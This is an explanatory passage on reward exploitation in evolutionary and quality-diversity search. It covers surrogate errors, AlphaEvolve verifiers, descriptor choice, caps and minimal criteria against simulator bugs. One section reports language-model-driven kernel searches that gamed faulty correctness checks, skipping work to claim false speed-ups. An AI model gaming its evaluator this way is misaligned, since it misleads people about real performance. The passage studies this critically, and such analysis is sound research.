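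Zhang and colleagues tested how far the predictions could be trusted. They filled an archive using a fully trained surrogate, played the archive's decks in SabberStone and sorted them into a new archive by their true results. The new archive retained 44 per cent of the decks. Only 3 per cent landed in the cell the surrogate had predicted, though the average deck landed just 2.45 cells away, counting steps along both axes.

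The 56 per cent of decks that dropped out were not necessarily all exploits. A deck drops out when a better one lands in the same cell, which can happen even if the surrogate predicted its fitness perfectly. If decks scatter at random over a patch of the grid with as many cells as decks, about 37 per cent of the cells will stay empty, and the same share of decks will lose their place to a better one. So small errors in the descriptors alone could explain a large part of the loss.

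The errors were fairly small. On decks from a separate run, the surrogate's typical error (the square root of the paper's mean squared error) was about 0.7 turns, 0.3 cards and 3.8 health points. The "true" result also depends partly on luck, since it comes from 200 games, so a deck might change cells if SabberStone played it again. The study doesn't measure how many decks would, or separate ordinary errors from decks that benefited from a specific weakness in the surrogate.

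There is also no sharp line between the two, because selection turns random errors into a consistent bias. Suppose 100 decks would all finish 10 health points ahead in real play, and the surrogate's prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. On average, the deck with the highest prediction will appear to finish nearly 20 points ahead, only because the surrogate overrated it more than the others.

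The same thing can happen with descriptors. If hardly any deck actually produces very long games, the cells for those games will fill mostly with decks whose game length the surrogate overestimated. In a single-objective search, errors in predicted game length would not affect which deck the search selects.

Retraining corrects both kinds of error, provided the new data comes from the decks the search chose. If the surrogate predicts a lead of 20 points and SabberStone gives 10, that deck enters the training data with its true result, and predictions for similar decks fall. The next inner loop searches elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates retrained this way with a fixed one trained only on random decks. All the results below come from games in SabberStone. The last column adds up the average health differences of all decks in the archive.

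| Search | Surrogate's training data | Cells filled | Total health difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a surrogate | none | 14.4% | 137 |
| Neural network, fixed | 10,000 random decks | 21.6% | 195 |
| Linear model, retrained | decks chosen by the search | 27.9% | 276 |
| Neural network, retrained | decks chosen by the search | 31.9% | 339 |

A simple linear model with the right data did better than a neural network without it. But the fixed network's best deck won 97 per cent of its games, about as often as the retrained models' best decks. Its errors mostly affected the variety of the archive, which suggests that a surrogate that can find one strong candidate may not be accurate enough to fill an archive with varied ones.

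Retraining worked here and failed with the handwritten digits, probably for several reasons. A deck can contain only zero, one or two copies of each of 180 cards, so there are far fewer possible decks than possible pictures. SabberStone also returned an exact correction for each deck, while the digit classifier learned only that certain pictures were wrong. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues' final archive contained only decks that SabberStone had played. A deck that the surrogate overrated wasted 200 simulated games, but it couldn't enter the archive with its inflated score.

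That protection doesn't cover errors in SabberStone itself. If the fan-built simulator gets a card's rules wrong, the search can collect decks that benefit from the mistake, and retraining will make the surrogate better at predicting the incorrect results.

### When a program marks the work

Since 2025, much of the interest in evolutionary search has moved to programs written by language models. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs instead of mutating them at random, and a separate program, usually written by the user, runs and scores each one. The highest-scoring programs become the parents for the next round.

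In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The researchers call the choice of verifier, the program that scores solutions, critical to performance and the quality of the results. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, likewise leaves the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

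A verifier could accept an invalid solution. For example, if a function must stay positive everywhere, a program that checks only a finite number of points would pass a function that dips below zero between them. Rounding errors could also make an invalid construction look slightly better than the true optimum.

Such a fault could spread in AlphaEvolve. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each evolved program is itself a search method with a time limit of perhaps 100 seconds. Its score depends on how much it improves the best construction so far. If an invalid construction became the record, all later programs would start from it, and a program that produced only valid constructions might never beat it.

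Mathematics offers an unusually good remedy, because someone can check the final object separately from the search that found it. This check serves the same purpose as testing a simulated gait on a real robot. For one problem about sets in finite fields, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

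Evaluator faults had a much larger effect on the search for faster *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a paper from Sakana AI, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used language models to evolve kernels for 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. A kernel had to match the output of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and its score was how many times faster it ran.

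The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 once the researchers excluded the tasks with known faults. Some of those tasks had outputs that barely changed from one test to the next, so a kernel could skip part of the work and still pass. A few kernels showed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and very few of these are enough to distort an average. If 197 tasks averaged 1.49 and three showed 110, the average for all 200 would be about 3.12.

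Other groups have re-tested kernels from the published archive of Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports that the median speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.13 to 0.82, meaning the typical kernel was slower than PyTorch, and that the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The paper warns that the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first came from scripts that were never released. When its researchers repeated the search with the fault repaired, they got a median speed-up of 1.10, so the method did find some real improvements.

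A speed-up can disappear for reasons other than cheating. In the figures *KernelFoundry* (2026) lists for individual operations, most fell when re-measured, but some rose. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out that newer versions of PyTorch and a different timing method can both change the comparison.

The objective rewarded these faults because a kernel that skipped work ran fast. Lange and colleagues' system had no behaviour descriptor, no cells and no reward for being different. It did encourage variety by using several language models and adding randomly chosen suggestions to the prompts, which may have helped it find loopholes.

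The archive probably helped the exploits spread. Lange and colleagues showed the language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest, so that the models could infer what made the later ones better. A kernel that achieved a 50-fold speed-up by cheating would come last, and so be presented as the best example. No one has reported running the system without this feedback, so the size of the effect is unknown.

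An archive also makes a bad result easier to replace. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* took the fastest kernel in Sakana AI's archive that had passed as correct and reviewed it for signs of gaming. If the kernel failed the review, the researchers tried the next fastest until they accepted one or ran out. If the search had kept only its best kernel for each problem, they would have had no replacement when that kernel failed.

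### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

A more ambitious proposal is to replace the hand-written measure of novelty itself. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a search that maximises any formula for novelty, diversity or interestingness tends to satisfy the formula without producing what its designers wanted. For example, an agent might generate endless trivial solutions that differ only superficially. The paper's examples include work by two of its own researchers, Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search.

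This claim is broader than the one about simulator bugs. A robot that falls over in a slightly new way is exploiting the novelty formula even if the simulator makes no errors. The paper supports the claim by citing earlier studies rather than by measuring how often the problem occurs.

OMNI chooses training tasks for a reinforcement learning agent with the help of a language model, which was trained on a great deal of human writing about what is interesting and what is dull. OMNI first weights each task by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. The language model is then given the tasks the agent already does well, and it labels the others as interesting or boring to learn. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

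One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It included 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a slightly different number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the agent were making equal progress on the interesting and boring tasks, and none on the rest, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote 14 per cent of its training to interesting tasks. With a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting, the figure would be over 99 per cent. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, in Crafter and two other environments. It used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

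The distractors in Crafter were obvious, though, and if the judge wrongly labels an interesting task as boring, the agent will practise that task a thousand times less than it should.

The judge also lacks the information needed to detect a simulator exploit. It receives task descriptions and the agent's success rates, and the game's code decides whether the agent succeeded. If an agent collected a diamond by slipping through a wall, OMNI would record a success at an interesting task.

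A judge that watched the behaviour itself might detect the wall, but it would then face the same pressure as AlexNet. AlexNet also learned from human judgements, in its case a million labelled photographs, and its mistakes on ordinary pictures did little to predict what evolution would find. In Crafter, the tasks came from a fixed list, so no search was evolving descriptions that the language model would rate highly. A search that could rewrite the tasks, or that selected behaviours by the model's verdict, would test the judge much harder.

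The kernel research gives some idea of how reliable more recent language models are as judges. Lange and colleagues used them to spot faulty kernels before testing on a graphics processor, with separate judges for compilation, memory access and numerical accuracy. After the researchers tuned the prompts on 30 kernels per judge, half of them faulty, the judges were right 82, 80 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That was accurate enough to save time, because every kernel the judges approved still had to run on a real processor. OMNI, by contrast, has no second test of whether a task is interesting.

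## Can a better choice of descriptor keep bugs out?

A designer who can't find every fault in a simulator can still keep the search from rewarding some bugs by choosing a suitable descriptor, because novelty depends only on the descriptor. Suppose a bug distorts some quantity, and the descriptor contains neither that quantity nor anything that depends on it. Robots that use the bug then have the same descriptors as robots that don't, so the bug doesn't make them more novel. The designer doesn't have to repair the physics, or even know how the fault works.

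Take the collision fault that throws a robot 100 metres, in a test that lasts 15 seconds. If the descriptor is final position, the throw lands far from everything in the archive and scores very highly. Now let the descriptor be the fraction of time that each foot touches the ground. The robot stands for 5 seconds, the fault throws it, and it lands on its back and stays there, so each foot has touched the ground for a third of the test. The same is true of a robot that stands for 5 seconds and topples over. Once the archive holds enough toppled robots, the throw scores almost nothing, and a 200-metre throw scores no more than a 100-metre one. (If fitness measures distance, the thrown robot can still win its cell in MAP-Elites, whatever the descriptor.)

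### Walking with no feet on the ground

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues published a method that lets a damaged six-legged robot find a new way to walk in under two minutes. According to Lehman and colleagues, MAP-Elites first built an archive of gaits in simulation. The descriptor was six numbers, the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the search looked for the fastest gait for every combination. After an injury, the robot used the archive to choose which gaits to try in the real world.

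One of the combinations was 0 per cent for all six feet. The team assumed that no gait could produce it, but MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation, so the robot's starting position didn't affect the result.

Lehman and colleagues list the gait among "unexpected, yet valid" solutions, and nothing in their account suggests faulty physics, since a leg can push against the floor with its elbow as well as with its foot. But they mention no trial of this gait on the real robot. Though the archive helped the real robot recover from damage, that doesn't show that this gait would have worked. An elbow sliding on a real floor might grip less well than the simulator predicted, as some of Huber's grasps did.

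A bug could have filled the same cell. If the contact code had failed to register feet resting lightly on the floor, a robot walking normally with light steps would also have recorded six zeros. MAP-Elites would have kept that robot instead if it had moved faster than the elbow-walker. The team found out what had happened by watching the video. A descriptor based on foot contact does not treat throws as novel, but it rewards any behaviour that reaches an unusual combination of contacts, even through an error in the contact code.

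### The gripper that shouldn't have opened

In another experiment from the same collection, Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find controllers that would make a robot arm move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and to launch it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box.

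Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its own base, drew the gripper back, and swept it quickly across the table. The blow forced the fingers open around the box, and they then held it firmly. The arm could now carry the box to a wide range of positions.

It's unclear whether a real arm could do this. Lehman and colleagues put the story under "unintended debugging", their heading for solutions that exploit bugs in simulations or hardware, but they don't name a bug or report a physical test. They may have put it there simply because the trick undid the researchers' handicap. They describe another arm under the same heading, whose main motor had stopped working because of a mistake in a new version of its simulator. It reached its targets by whipping its elbow round until inertia turned the whole robot. The bug there was the dead motor, and the movement that compensated for it may have been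 physically realistic.

Whether the gripper's grasp was a simulator exploit or an unintended valid solution depends on how strongly real locked fingers would resist and whether the blow would damage them. If the simulated joints gave way too easily, it was an exploit.

Suppose the joints did give way too easily. The fault would have distorted the position of the fingers. The search rewarded new positions of the box instead, but it would still have favoured the fault, because an arm can carry a box to places where it can't push one. To keep such a bug out, the descriptor would have to omit every quantity that the bug can give new values. Here that includes the position of the box, which the researchers wanted to vary.

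### How much can a descriptor leave out?

If omitting information keeps some bugs out, a designer might want the descriptor to record as little as possible. Lehman and Stanley used the hard maze, with all its outer walls in place, to test how much information novelty search can do without.

Lehman and Stanley first lengthened the descriptor. Instead of recording only where the robot stopped, they sampled its position at up to 200 moments during the test, which gave up to 400 numbers. The search still solved the maze without any significant loss of performance, even though endless variations of pointless wandering could now count as novel. They suggest that it helped that NEAT tries small networks before larger ones, because chaotic wandering generally takes a larger network.

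They then made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to a grid so fine that it changed almost nothing, with 40 runs on each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Performance was noticeably worse only on the two coarsest grids. The four-by-four grid was the worst, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with exact positions.

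Distance to the goal, which fitness also measures, did far worse as a descriptor. Only 11 of 40 runs solved the task, though that still beat fitness-based search.

The grid and the fitness score both merge different outcomes, but the grid merges only those that end close together. A robot in a dead end and a robot halfway along the true route usually stop in different squares, even on a coarse grid. But they may well be equally far from the goal, so if the dead end comes first, a search guided by fitness has no reason to keep the robot on the true route. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution stepping stones, and conclude that merging does harm when it hides them.

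The same choices affect which bugs the search rewards, although these experiments didn't test that. With final position as the descriptor, a robot gets no reward for passing through a wall to a spot that others have reached by driving around it. A descriptor with 200 samples of the robot's position does reward the shortcut. If the robot was 5 units away from the others' path at 100 of those samples, its squared distance from them is 100 × 5² = 2,500.

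A coarse grid hides faults that move a robot within a single square, but a fault that throws the robot across the maze still earns full credit for novelty. Using distance to the goal as the descriptor would hide more faults, because a robot that slipped through a wall would have the same descriptor as any other robot at that distance. In the maze, however, this descriptor also hid the way to the goal. A designer would like a descriptor that groups exploits with ordinary behaviour and keeps the stepping stones distinct, but usually can't identify either in advance.

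### Descriptors that lead towards the task

Lehman and Stanley advise treating behaviours as the same if they differ only in ways unrelated to the objective. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, studied descriptors that capture only such differences. They call a descriptor *aligned* if finding new behaviours tends to lead to higher fitness. In a maze, final position is aligned, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal.

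Their unaligned descriptor divided each test into fifths and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns, and a robot can produce all of them without reaching the goal. The researchers compared 15 search methods in three mazes, running each method 20 times in each maze.

Every method found solutions in the easiest maze. In the two harder ones, all the searches driven only by facing direction did significantly worse than a plain search for fitness, while those that used final position did significantly better. Only one of the direction-based methods found any solutions in the hardest maze, and it found two in 20 runs. Searches that used final position even did better at collecting good robots for many different patterns of facing direction, which was the kind of variety the researchers wanted.

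Facing direction would be a good descriptor for excluding bugs, because a robot that slips through a wall while facing north has the same descriptor as any other robot facing north. But final position, the descriptor that led the search to the goal, also rewards a throw.

The conflict goes beyond mazes. Pugh, Soros and Stanley note that in a highly aligned descriptor, each value goes with only a narrow range of fitness. In the extreme case, fitness is a function of the descriptor:

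f = g(b)

If the descriptor is perfectly aligned, two robots with the same descriptor b have the same fitness f. If a bug gives a robot a higher fitness than any earlier robot, that robot's descriptor must also be new, so the descriptor can't hide the bug.

Using both descriptors doesn't avoid the conflict, because adding a second one can help the search but doesn't remove any of the bugs that the first one rewards. The most consistent method in the study scored each robot on the novelty of its final position, the novelty of its facing direction, and how it compared with robots that faced similar directions. This method was among the best at collecting varied, successful robots in all three mazes. But a thrown robot would still earn a high novelty score for its position, however ordinary its facing direction.

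### Descriptors from a formula

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* describes a method intended to reduce the role of the designer's intuition, which can bias a search when nobody knows in advance which behaviours matter. The designer writes a formal description of the robots, objects and walls in a task. A program then computes features such as the average state of the robots and the distances between groups, and combines their average and final values into a descriptor. In three simulated tasks for groups of robots, these descriptors performed about as well as hand-made ones.

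The method can also weight each feature by its relevance to the task. It multiplies feature k by

δ + I(F; k)

where I(F; k) is the mutual information between the feature and fitness, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The constant δ, set to 0.25, ensures that no feature disappears completely. As a result, the descriptor never fully omits a feature that a bug distorts. If the bug also affects fitness, the weight of that feature may rise, which makes the bug's results more novel.

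Before applying the weights, the program divides each feature by its standard deviation in the current population, so that features with large units don't dominate. One extreme result can inflate that standard deviation. If 99 robots have walked distances spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, the standard deviation is about 2.9 metres. Adding one robot thrown 100 metres raises it to about 9.9. Relative to the other features, differences between the walkers' distances then count for less than a third of what they did before. A single exploit can therefore make legitimate progress look less novel, which it couldn't do if novelty were measured by unscaled distances to nearest neighbours.

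### Descriptors learned during the search

A neural network can also learn the descriptor from data. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Those numbers are the descriptor. The network also learns a set of reference points, which become the cells of a MAP-Elites grid.

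For a wheeled robot, the network's input was a 64-by-64-pixel image of the robot's final position. The network compressed the image to two numbers, and the grid had 2,000 cells. Every five rounds, the network trained on images the search had produced. The cells then moved, and the program reassigned the archived robots to them.

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis say that the resulting grid contains only behaviours the robot can produce. This helped in an L-shaped environment, where the learned grid led to much better coverage than a hand-made one, which would include cells that no robot could reach. But a simulated robot can also produce behaviours that depend on a bug, and a grid learned from its results may include cells for them.

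A new exploit might not get its own cells immediately. According to the paper, the network is likely to represent newly found behaviours poorly until its training has settled. The first thrown robots could therefore be placed in the same cell as ordinary robots and lose to a fitter one. Their images would still enter the training data, because the program saves the data from every test, even when it discards the robot. In the wheeled-robot experiments, the researchers removed near-identical images to balance the data, which would give rare images more influence. Later training could then separate the throws from other behaviours.

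If the input image covers only the maze, every robot thrown out produces the same picture of an empty maze. The network could not tell a 100-metre throw from a 200-metre one, so the fault might fill only one cell.

TAXONS, an earlier method that Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis describe, could reward a glitch sooner. In about half of its rounds, it selects robots by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs their images. An image unlike anything in the training data would tend to score well, whether a new skill or a physics error produced it.

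Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a much fuller record, made up of the states a robot passes through and the actions it takes in them. They want to avoid hand-made descriptors, which confine diversity to dimensions that someone chose in advance. For a policy π, they use

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

ρ(s, a) is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s, with a factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Under standard assumptions, no two policies have the same ρ. The method turns each policy's ρ into a long list of numbers, then finds a few axes along which the archived policies differ most. It gives fitter policies more influence over those axes.

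If the simulator's state included the foot's position, the full record would include a foot below the floor, but the descriptor's few axes might leave that out. But if a bug produced very fit robots with varied behaviour, the weighting could shift the axes towards differences between exploits, which would make the descriptor especially good at telling them apart.

These are predictions based on how the methods work. No published experiment appears to have deliberately added a physics fault to a simulator and checked whether a learned descriptor mapped it to a separate region.

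Training the network beforehand on outside data might avoid the problem. If all the examples came from a real robot, none would show a simulator bug, so nothing in its training would lead the network to reserve space for one. But its response to a glitch would still be unpredictable, as AlexNet's response to evolved pictures was, and it might place the glitch far from everything else. The choice of examples would also limit what the search could recognise as new. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality-diversity search to synthesised sound, similarly notes that descriptors from trained classifiers can inherit the biases of their training data.

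### What does the designer need to know?

Each descriptor hides some faults and rewards others. The table shows how three faults would appear under three of the descriptors above, assuming the archive already holds plenty of ordinary behaviour.

| Fault | Final position | Path of 200 positions | Foot-contact time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision throws the robot 100 metres | new | new | ordinary |
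| The robot slips through a wall to a spot that others have reached | ordinary | new | ordinary |
| The contact code misses a foot resting on the floor | ordinary | ordinary | may be new |

A designer who worries about throws would choose foot-contact time, and one who distrusts the contact code would choose final position. Each needs some idea of what the bug is likely to distort and what else that would affect, but they would need to know more to repair it. For example, someone using a commercial physics engine may know that its contact forces are unreliable without being able to find the faulty line of code.

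General experience with simulators can help too. They tend to model gravity more accurately than contact, so a designer could prefer descriptors that depend mostly on the reliable parts of the physics, such as where a thrown ball lands. But the landing point also depends on how the gripper released the ball, so an error in the simulated contact can still affect the descriptor.

Designers cannot predict every fault from experience. Feldt learned of the overflow in his aircraft simulator only because evolution had exploited it, and by then repairing the formula would have been simpler than designing a descriptor to avoid it.

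## Does limiting the behaviour space remove the incentive?

A designer who can't predict which quantities a bug will distort can instead limit the novelty score that any strange reading can receive. Novelty search seems to need some limit even when the simulator works correctly. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, which let the robot drive into a vast empty area. Novelty search solved this open maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 runs when all the walls were in place.

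In the closed maze, a robot that learns to avoid walls can reach places where no robot has stopped before, so the search rewards it for learning something useful. In the open maze, a robot can get as much reward by driving off in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, which teaches it nothing about the maze. The search filled up with these easy variations, even though no bug was involved.

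Fitness-based search, which rewards closeness to the goal, solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs. This is not significantly different from novelty search's 5. Novelty search's failure there is therefore a reason to limit it, but doesn't suggest that fitness-based search would have worked.

A bug that produces impossible outcomes could have the same effect as removing the walls. If a collision bug let robots pass through the outer wall of the closed maze, the search would again have endless new stopping places outside.

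### Where can a designer put the limit?

Walls limit what a robot can do. They need no change to the search algorithm, but they work only if the collision code works, and a designer worried about physics bugs may not trust that code.

A cap limits what the program records. If the cap is 10 metres, the simulator can still throw a robot 100 metres, but the descriptor will read 10.

A minimal criterion is a requirement that a robot must meet before it can be rewarded for novelty, such as staying inside the maze or never gaining energy from nowhere. If the robot fails, its novelty score is zero, however unusual its behaviour was.

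### What does a cap do to a 100-metre throw?

Suppose again that the descriptor is distance travelled and k is 3. The table compares novelty scores with and without a 10-metre cap. The archive holds one robot at each whole metre in the range shown, plus any earlier throws, each exactly 100 metres long.

| Archive | New robot | Score without a cap | Score with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | thrown 100 m | 91 | 1.0 |
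| 0 to 4 m | walks 5 m | 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 4 m | thrown 100 m | 97 | 7 |
| 0 to 4 m and one throw | thrown 100 m | 64.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 to 4 m and two throws | thrown 100 m | 32 | 2 |
| 0 to 4 m and three throws | thrown 100 m | 0 | 0 |

If earlier robots have already covered the whole range, the cap works well. The thrown robot's neighbours are at 10, 9 and 8 metres, so it scores (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.0, little more than the 0.83 that a 5.5-metre walk would earn.

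Early in a run, the cap is much less effective. If the best walkers have reached only 4 metres, the thrown robot scores (6 + 7 + 8) / 3 = 7, while a robot that walks 5 metres scores 2. The cap has reduced the thrown robot's score from nearly 50 times the walker's to 3.5 times, but it is still higher. An algorithm that selects by rank would treat a score of 7 much like a score of 97, since either would come first.

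The cap is more effective against a bug with an adjustable effect. Without a cap, throws of 100, 130, 160 and 190 metres all count as different behaviours. After the first three have entered the archive, the 190-metre throw still scores (30 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 60. With the cap, all four are recorded as 10 metres, so the last scores zero. Robots thrown in different directions still count as different if the descriptor also records direction.

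A cap doesn't change the score of a bug that stays within the range. A fault that moves a robot 8 metres scores 5 against the archive that ends at 4 metres, with or without the cap. The cap also doesn't affect a robot that slips through a wall and stops at an ordinary spot.

The cap can also lower the novelty score of legitimate behaviour, because it places thrown robots next to walkers in behaviour space. Suppose three thrown robots are capped at 10 metres. If robots later walk every distance up to 9 metres, the first one to walk 10 metres scores 0 instead of 2. A robot that sets a real record by walking 11 metres is also capped at 10 and scores 0.

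Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that a descriptor should merge two genomes if their descendants have the same chances of reaching each level of fitness, because exploring both would be redundant. Merging genomes with different prospects can hide a promising one. Their experiments in an artificial problem and several mazes largely supported this. A robot thrown 100 metres and one thrown 130 metres probably have similar prospects, so merging them saves effort. But the cap also merges them with the robot that walked 10 metres, whose descendants are much more likely to walk well. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that a designer can't calculate these prospects in a real task. Still, a designer can often guess that a thrown robot and a walking one have different prospects.

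### How does software treat readings outside the range?

The grid in MAP-Elites needs a range for each descriptor, so the software must either move a reading outside that range to the nearest edge cell or reject the candidate. In QDax, a software library for quality-diversity search, the user sets a minimum and a maximum, which are used to place the centres of the cells. According to the source code in QDax's *Containers*, each candidate then goes into the cell with the nearest centre. The code doesn't check whether the reading was in range, so a robot thrown 100 metres ends up in an edge cell.

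Once the thrown robot is assigned to a cell, it competes for that cell on fitness, which the behaviour range doesn't cap. If fitness measures distance, the thrown robot has a fitness of 100, so it replaces a robot that walked 10 metres, and no legitimate walker will ever replace it.

The range also has to be tight. One QDax example for simulated walking robots sets a range from −30 to 30 and uses 1,024 cells. Suppose this range applies to both coordinates of a robot's final position, in metres, and the cells form a 32 by 32 grid. Every robot thrown out of range lands in one of the 124 cells around the border, about 12 per cent of the map. But if robots can walk at most 10 metres in the time allowed, they can reach only the central part of the map, about 9 per cent of its area. A bug that throws robots moderate distances could fill the remaining 91 per cent without sending any out of range.

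QDax stores the original reading with each candidate, so after a run a user can list every candidate whose stored reading lies outside the range and watch those first. This finds the 100-metre throws but not the 20-metre ones.

A user who prefers to reject out-of-range candidates can easily do so by assigning them a fitness of minus infinity in their own program. The QDax code treats an empty cell as having that same fitness and admits a newcomer only if its fitness is strictly higher, so these candidates can't enter any cell. Rejection would keep the thrown robot from taking an edge cell, but it would also discard a robot that went beyond the range without exploiting the simulator.

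QDax also has a separate archive without cells, so the range of the grid doesn't apply to it. This archive measures novelty as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours. With k = 3 neighbours and an archive that covers 0 to 10 metres, an 11-metre walk would score about 4.7 and a 100-metre throw about 8,282. One typical use is to calculate the diversity reward for QDPG, a reinforcement learning method where the size of the reward can matter as well as the ranking.

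The same code could give a simulator crash an even larger reward. When a physics calculation breaks down, it often returns NaN ("not a number"). This archive also marks its empty slots with NaN, and the code replaces any undefined distance with an effectively infinite one so that those slots don't count as neighbours. A candidate whose descriptor is NaN would therefore be treated as infinitely far from everything. Adding it to the archive wouldn't reduce the reward for the next crash, because the code would treat the stored NaN as an empty slot. A user can prevent this by checking for NaN before calculating novelty, and any cap on the behaviour space should include that check.

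### Requiring candidates to pass a test first

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley built such a criterion into a method called *minimal criteria novelty search*. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius report in *Constrained Novelty Search* that, in mazes without outer walls, the method did better than ordinary novelty search, which wandered outside. The criterion restored some of the guidance that outer walls provide.

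The criterion has an advantage over a cap against simulator exploits, because a 100-metre throw that fails the test scores 0 even at the start of a run, when a cap would still give it 7. A criterion can also catch an exploit whose descriptor is ordinary, because the test can use information that the descriptor leaves out. For example, it could reject a robot that reached a spot by passing through a wall that other robots had driven around to get there.

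The designer still has to decide whether failed candidates count as neighbours when measuring novelty. Liapis and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a penalty should affect the distance between a candidate that passes and one that fails. If the archive includes rejected candidates, a legitimate robot that behaves similarly to them will look less novel than it should. Comparing candidates only with others that have passed avoids this.

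### What if hardly anything passes?

If the criterion is so strict that every candidate fails, they all score zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between parents. It then searches at random until a candidate passes. Lehman and Stanley warned of this and suggested starting with at least one candidate known to pass.

Liapis and colleagues measured the problem on maps for strategy games. Each map is a grid of tiles, some impassable, with player bases and resources to collect. A map is playable only if a path connects every base to all the other bases and resources. A map's novelty depends on how many of its tiles differ from those of similar maps. Random generation produced 852 playable maps per million at medium size and only 10 per million at large size.

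They compared ordinary novelty search and minimal criteria novelty search with two methods of their own, which keep playable and unplayable maps in separate populations. Both methods reward novelty among the playable maps. In the first, *feasible-infeasible novelty search* or FINS, the unplayable maps evolve towards playability. Their score is

u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (RB)

where B and R are the numbers of bases and resources, u_b is the number of blocked paths between bases, and u_r is the number of blocked paths between bases and resources. A lower score is better. A map with 4 bases and 10 resources that has two blocked paths to resources, and none between bases, scores 2/40 = 0.05. The other method, FI2NS, ignores this score and rewards novelty among the unplayable maps too. In both methods, an offspring that becomes playable moves to the playable population.

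Each method had 50 runs of 100 generations with 100 maps. The results below are for runs that made new maps mostly by combining two parents. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between playable maps in the final population.

| Method | Runs that found a playable map, medium | Runs that found one, large | Diversity, medium | Diversity, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary novelty search | 50 | 34 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
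| Minimal criteria | 43 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| FINS | 50 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| FI2NS | 50 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Minimal criteria search succeeded in only 7 of the 50 runs on large maps, about as many as random generation would. Each run tests about 10,000 maps, and that many random large maps have roughly a one in ten chance of including a playable one, so about 5 of the 50 runs would succeed by chance. On medium maps, the method did worse than generating fresh random maps. Ten thousand of those would include about nine playable ones on average, so nearly every run should have succeeded, but 7 failed, probably because combining parents mostly reshuffles the tiles already in the population.

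Ordinary novelty search found a playable map in 34 runs on large maps, but nothing in the method favoured keeping it, and the final populations contained an average of 0.1 playable maps. When minimal criteria search did find a playable map, about 86 of its 100 final maps were playable. They resembled one another, though, probably because the method had discarded every unplayable map that might have led to a different playable one.

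Starvation depended heavily on how the search made new maps. When Liapis and colleagues used mutation alone, all four methods found playable maps in every run at every map size. Minimal criteria search still took longer than FINS on large maps (about 20 generations compared with 6), but both reached a final diversity of about 0.54.

A physics test would probably leave a search with too few valid candidates less often than the playability test did. Most random maps are unplayable, but most random robot controllers produce physically possible behaviour, because a robot can fall over or stand still without exploiting a bug. The risk is greater for criteria that also require skill, such as walking at least a metre.

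### Could the laws of physics supply the test?

Some physical checks need no simulation. Liapis and colleagues, for example, mention a candidate with negative mass, which a physics model can't simulate. Checks on a robot's movement are harder to design because the simulator's ordinary errors can look like small exploits.

An energy limit could stop the 100-metre throw. Suppose the robot has a mass of 10 kilograms and its motors can deliver at most 200 watts combined. Ignoring air resistance, the robot needs about 4,900 joules of kinetic energy to fly 100 metres at the best launch angle. The motors can supply at most 3,000 joules in a 15-second test, so a program that checks the robot's energy against this limit would reject the throw. But a 50-metre throw needs only about 2,450 joules and would pass.

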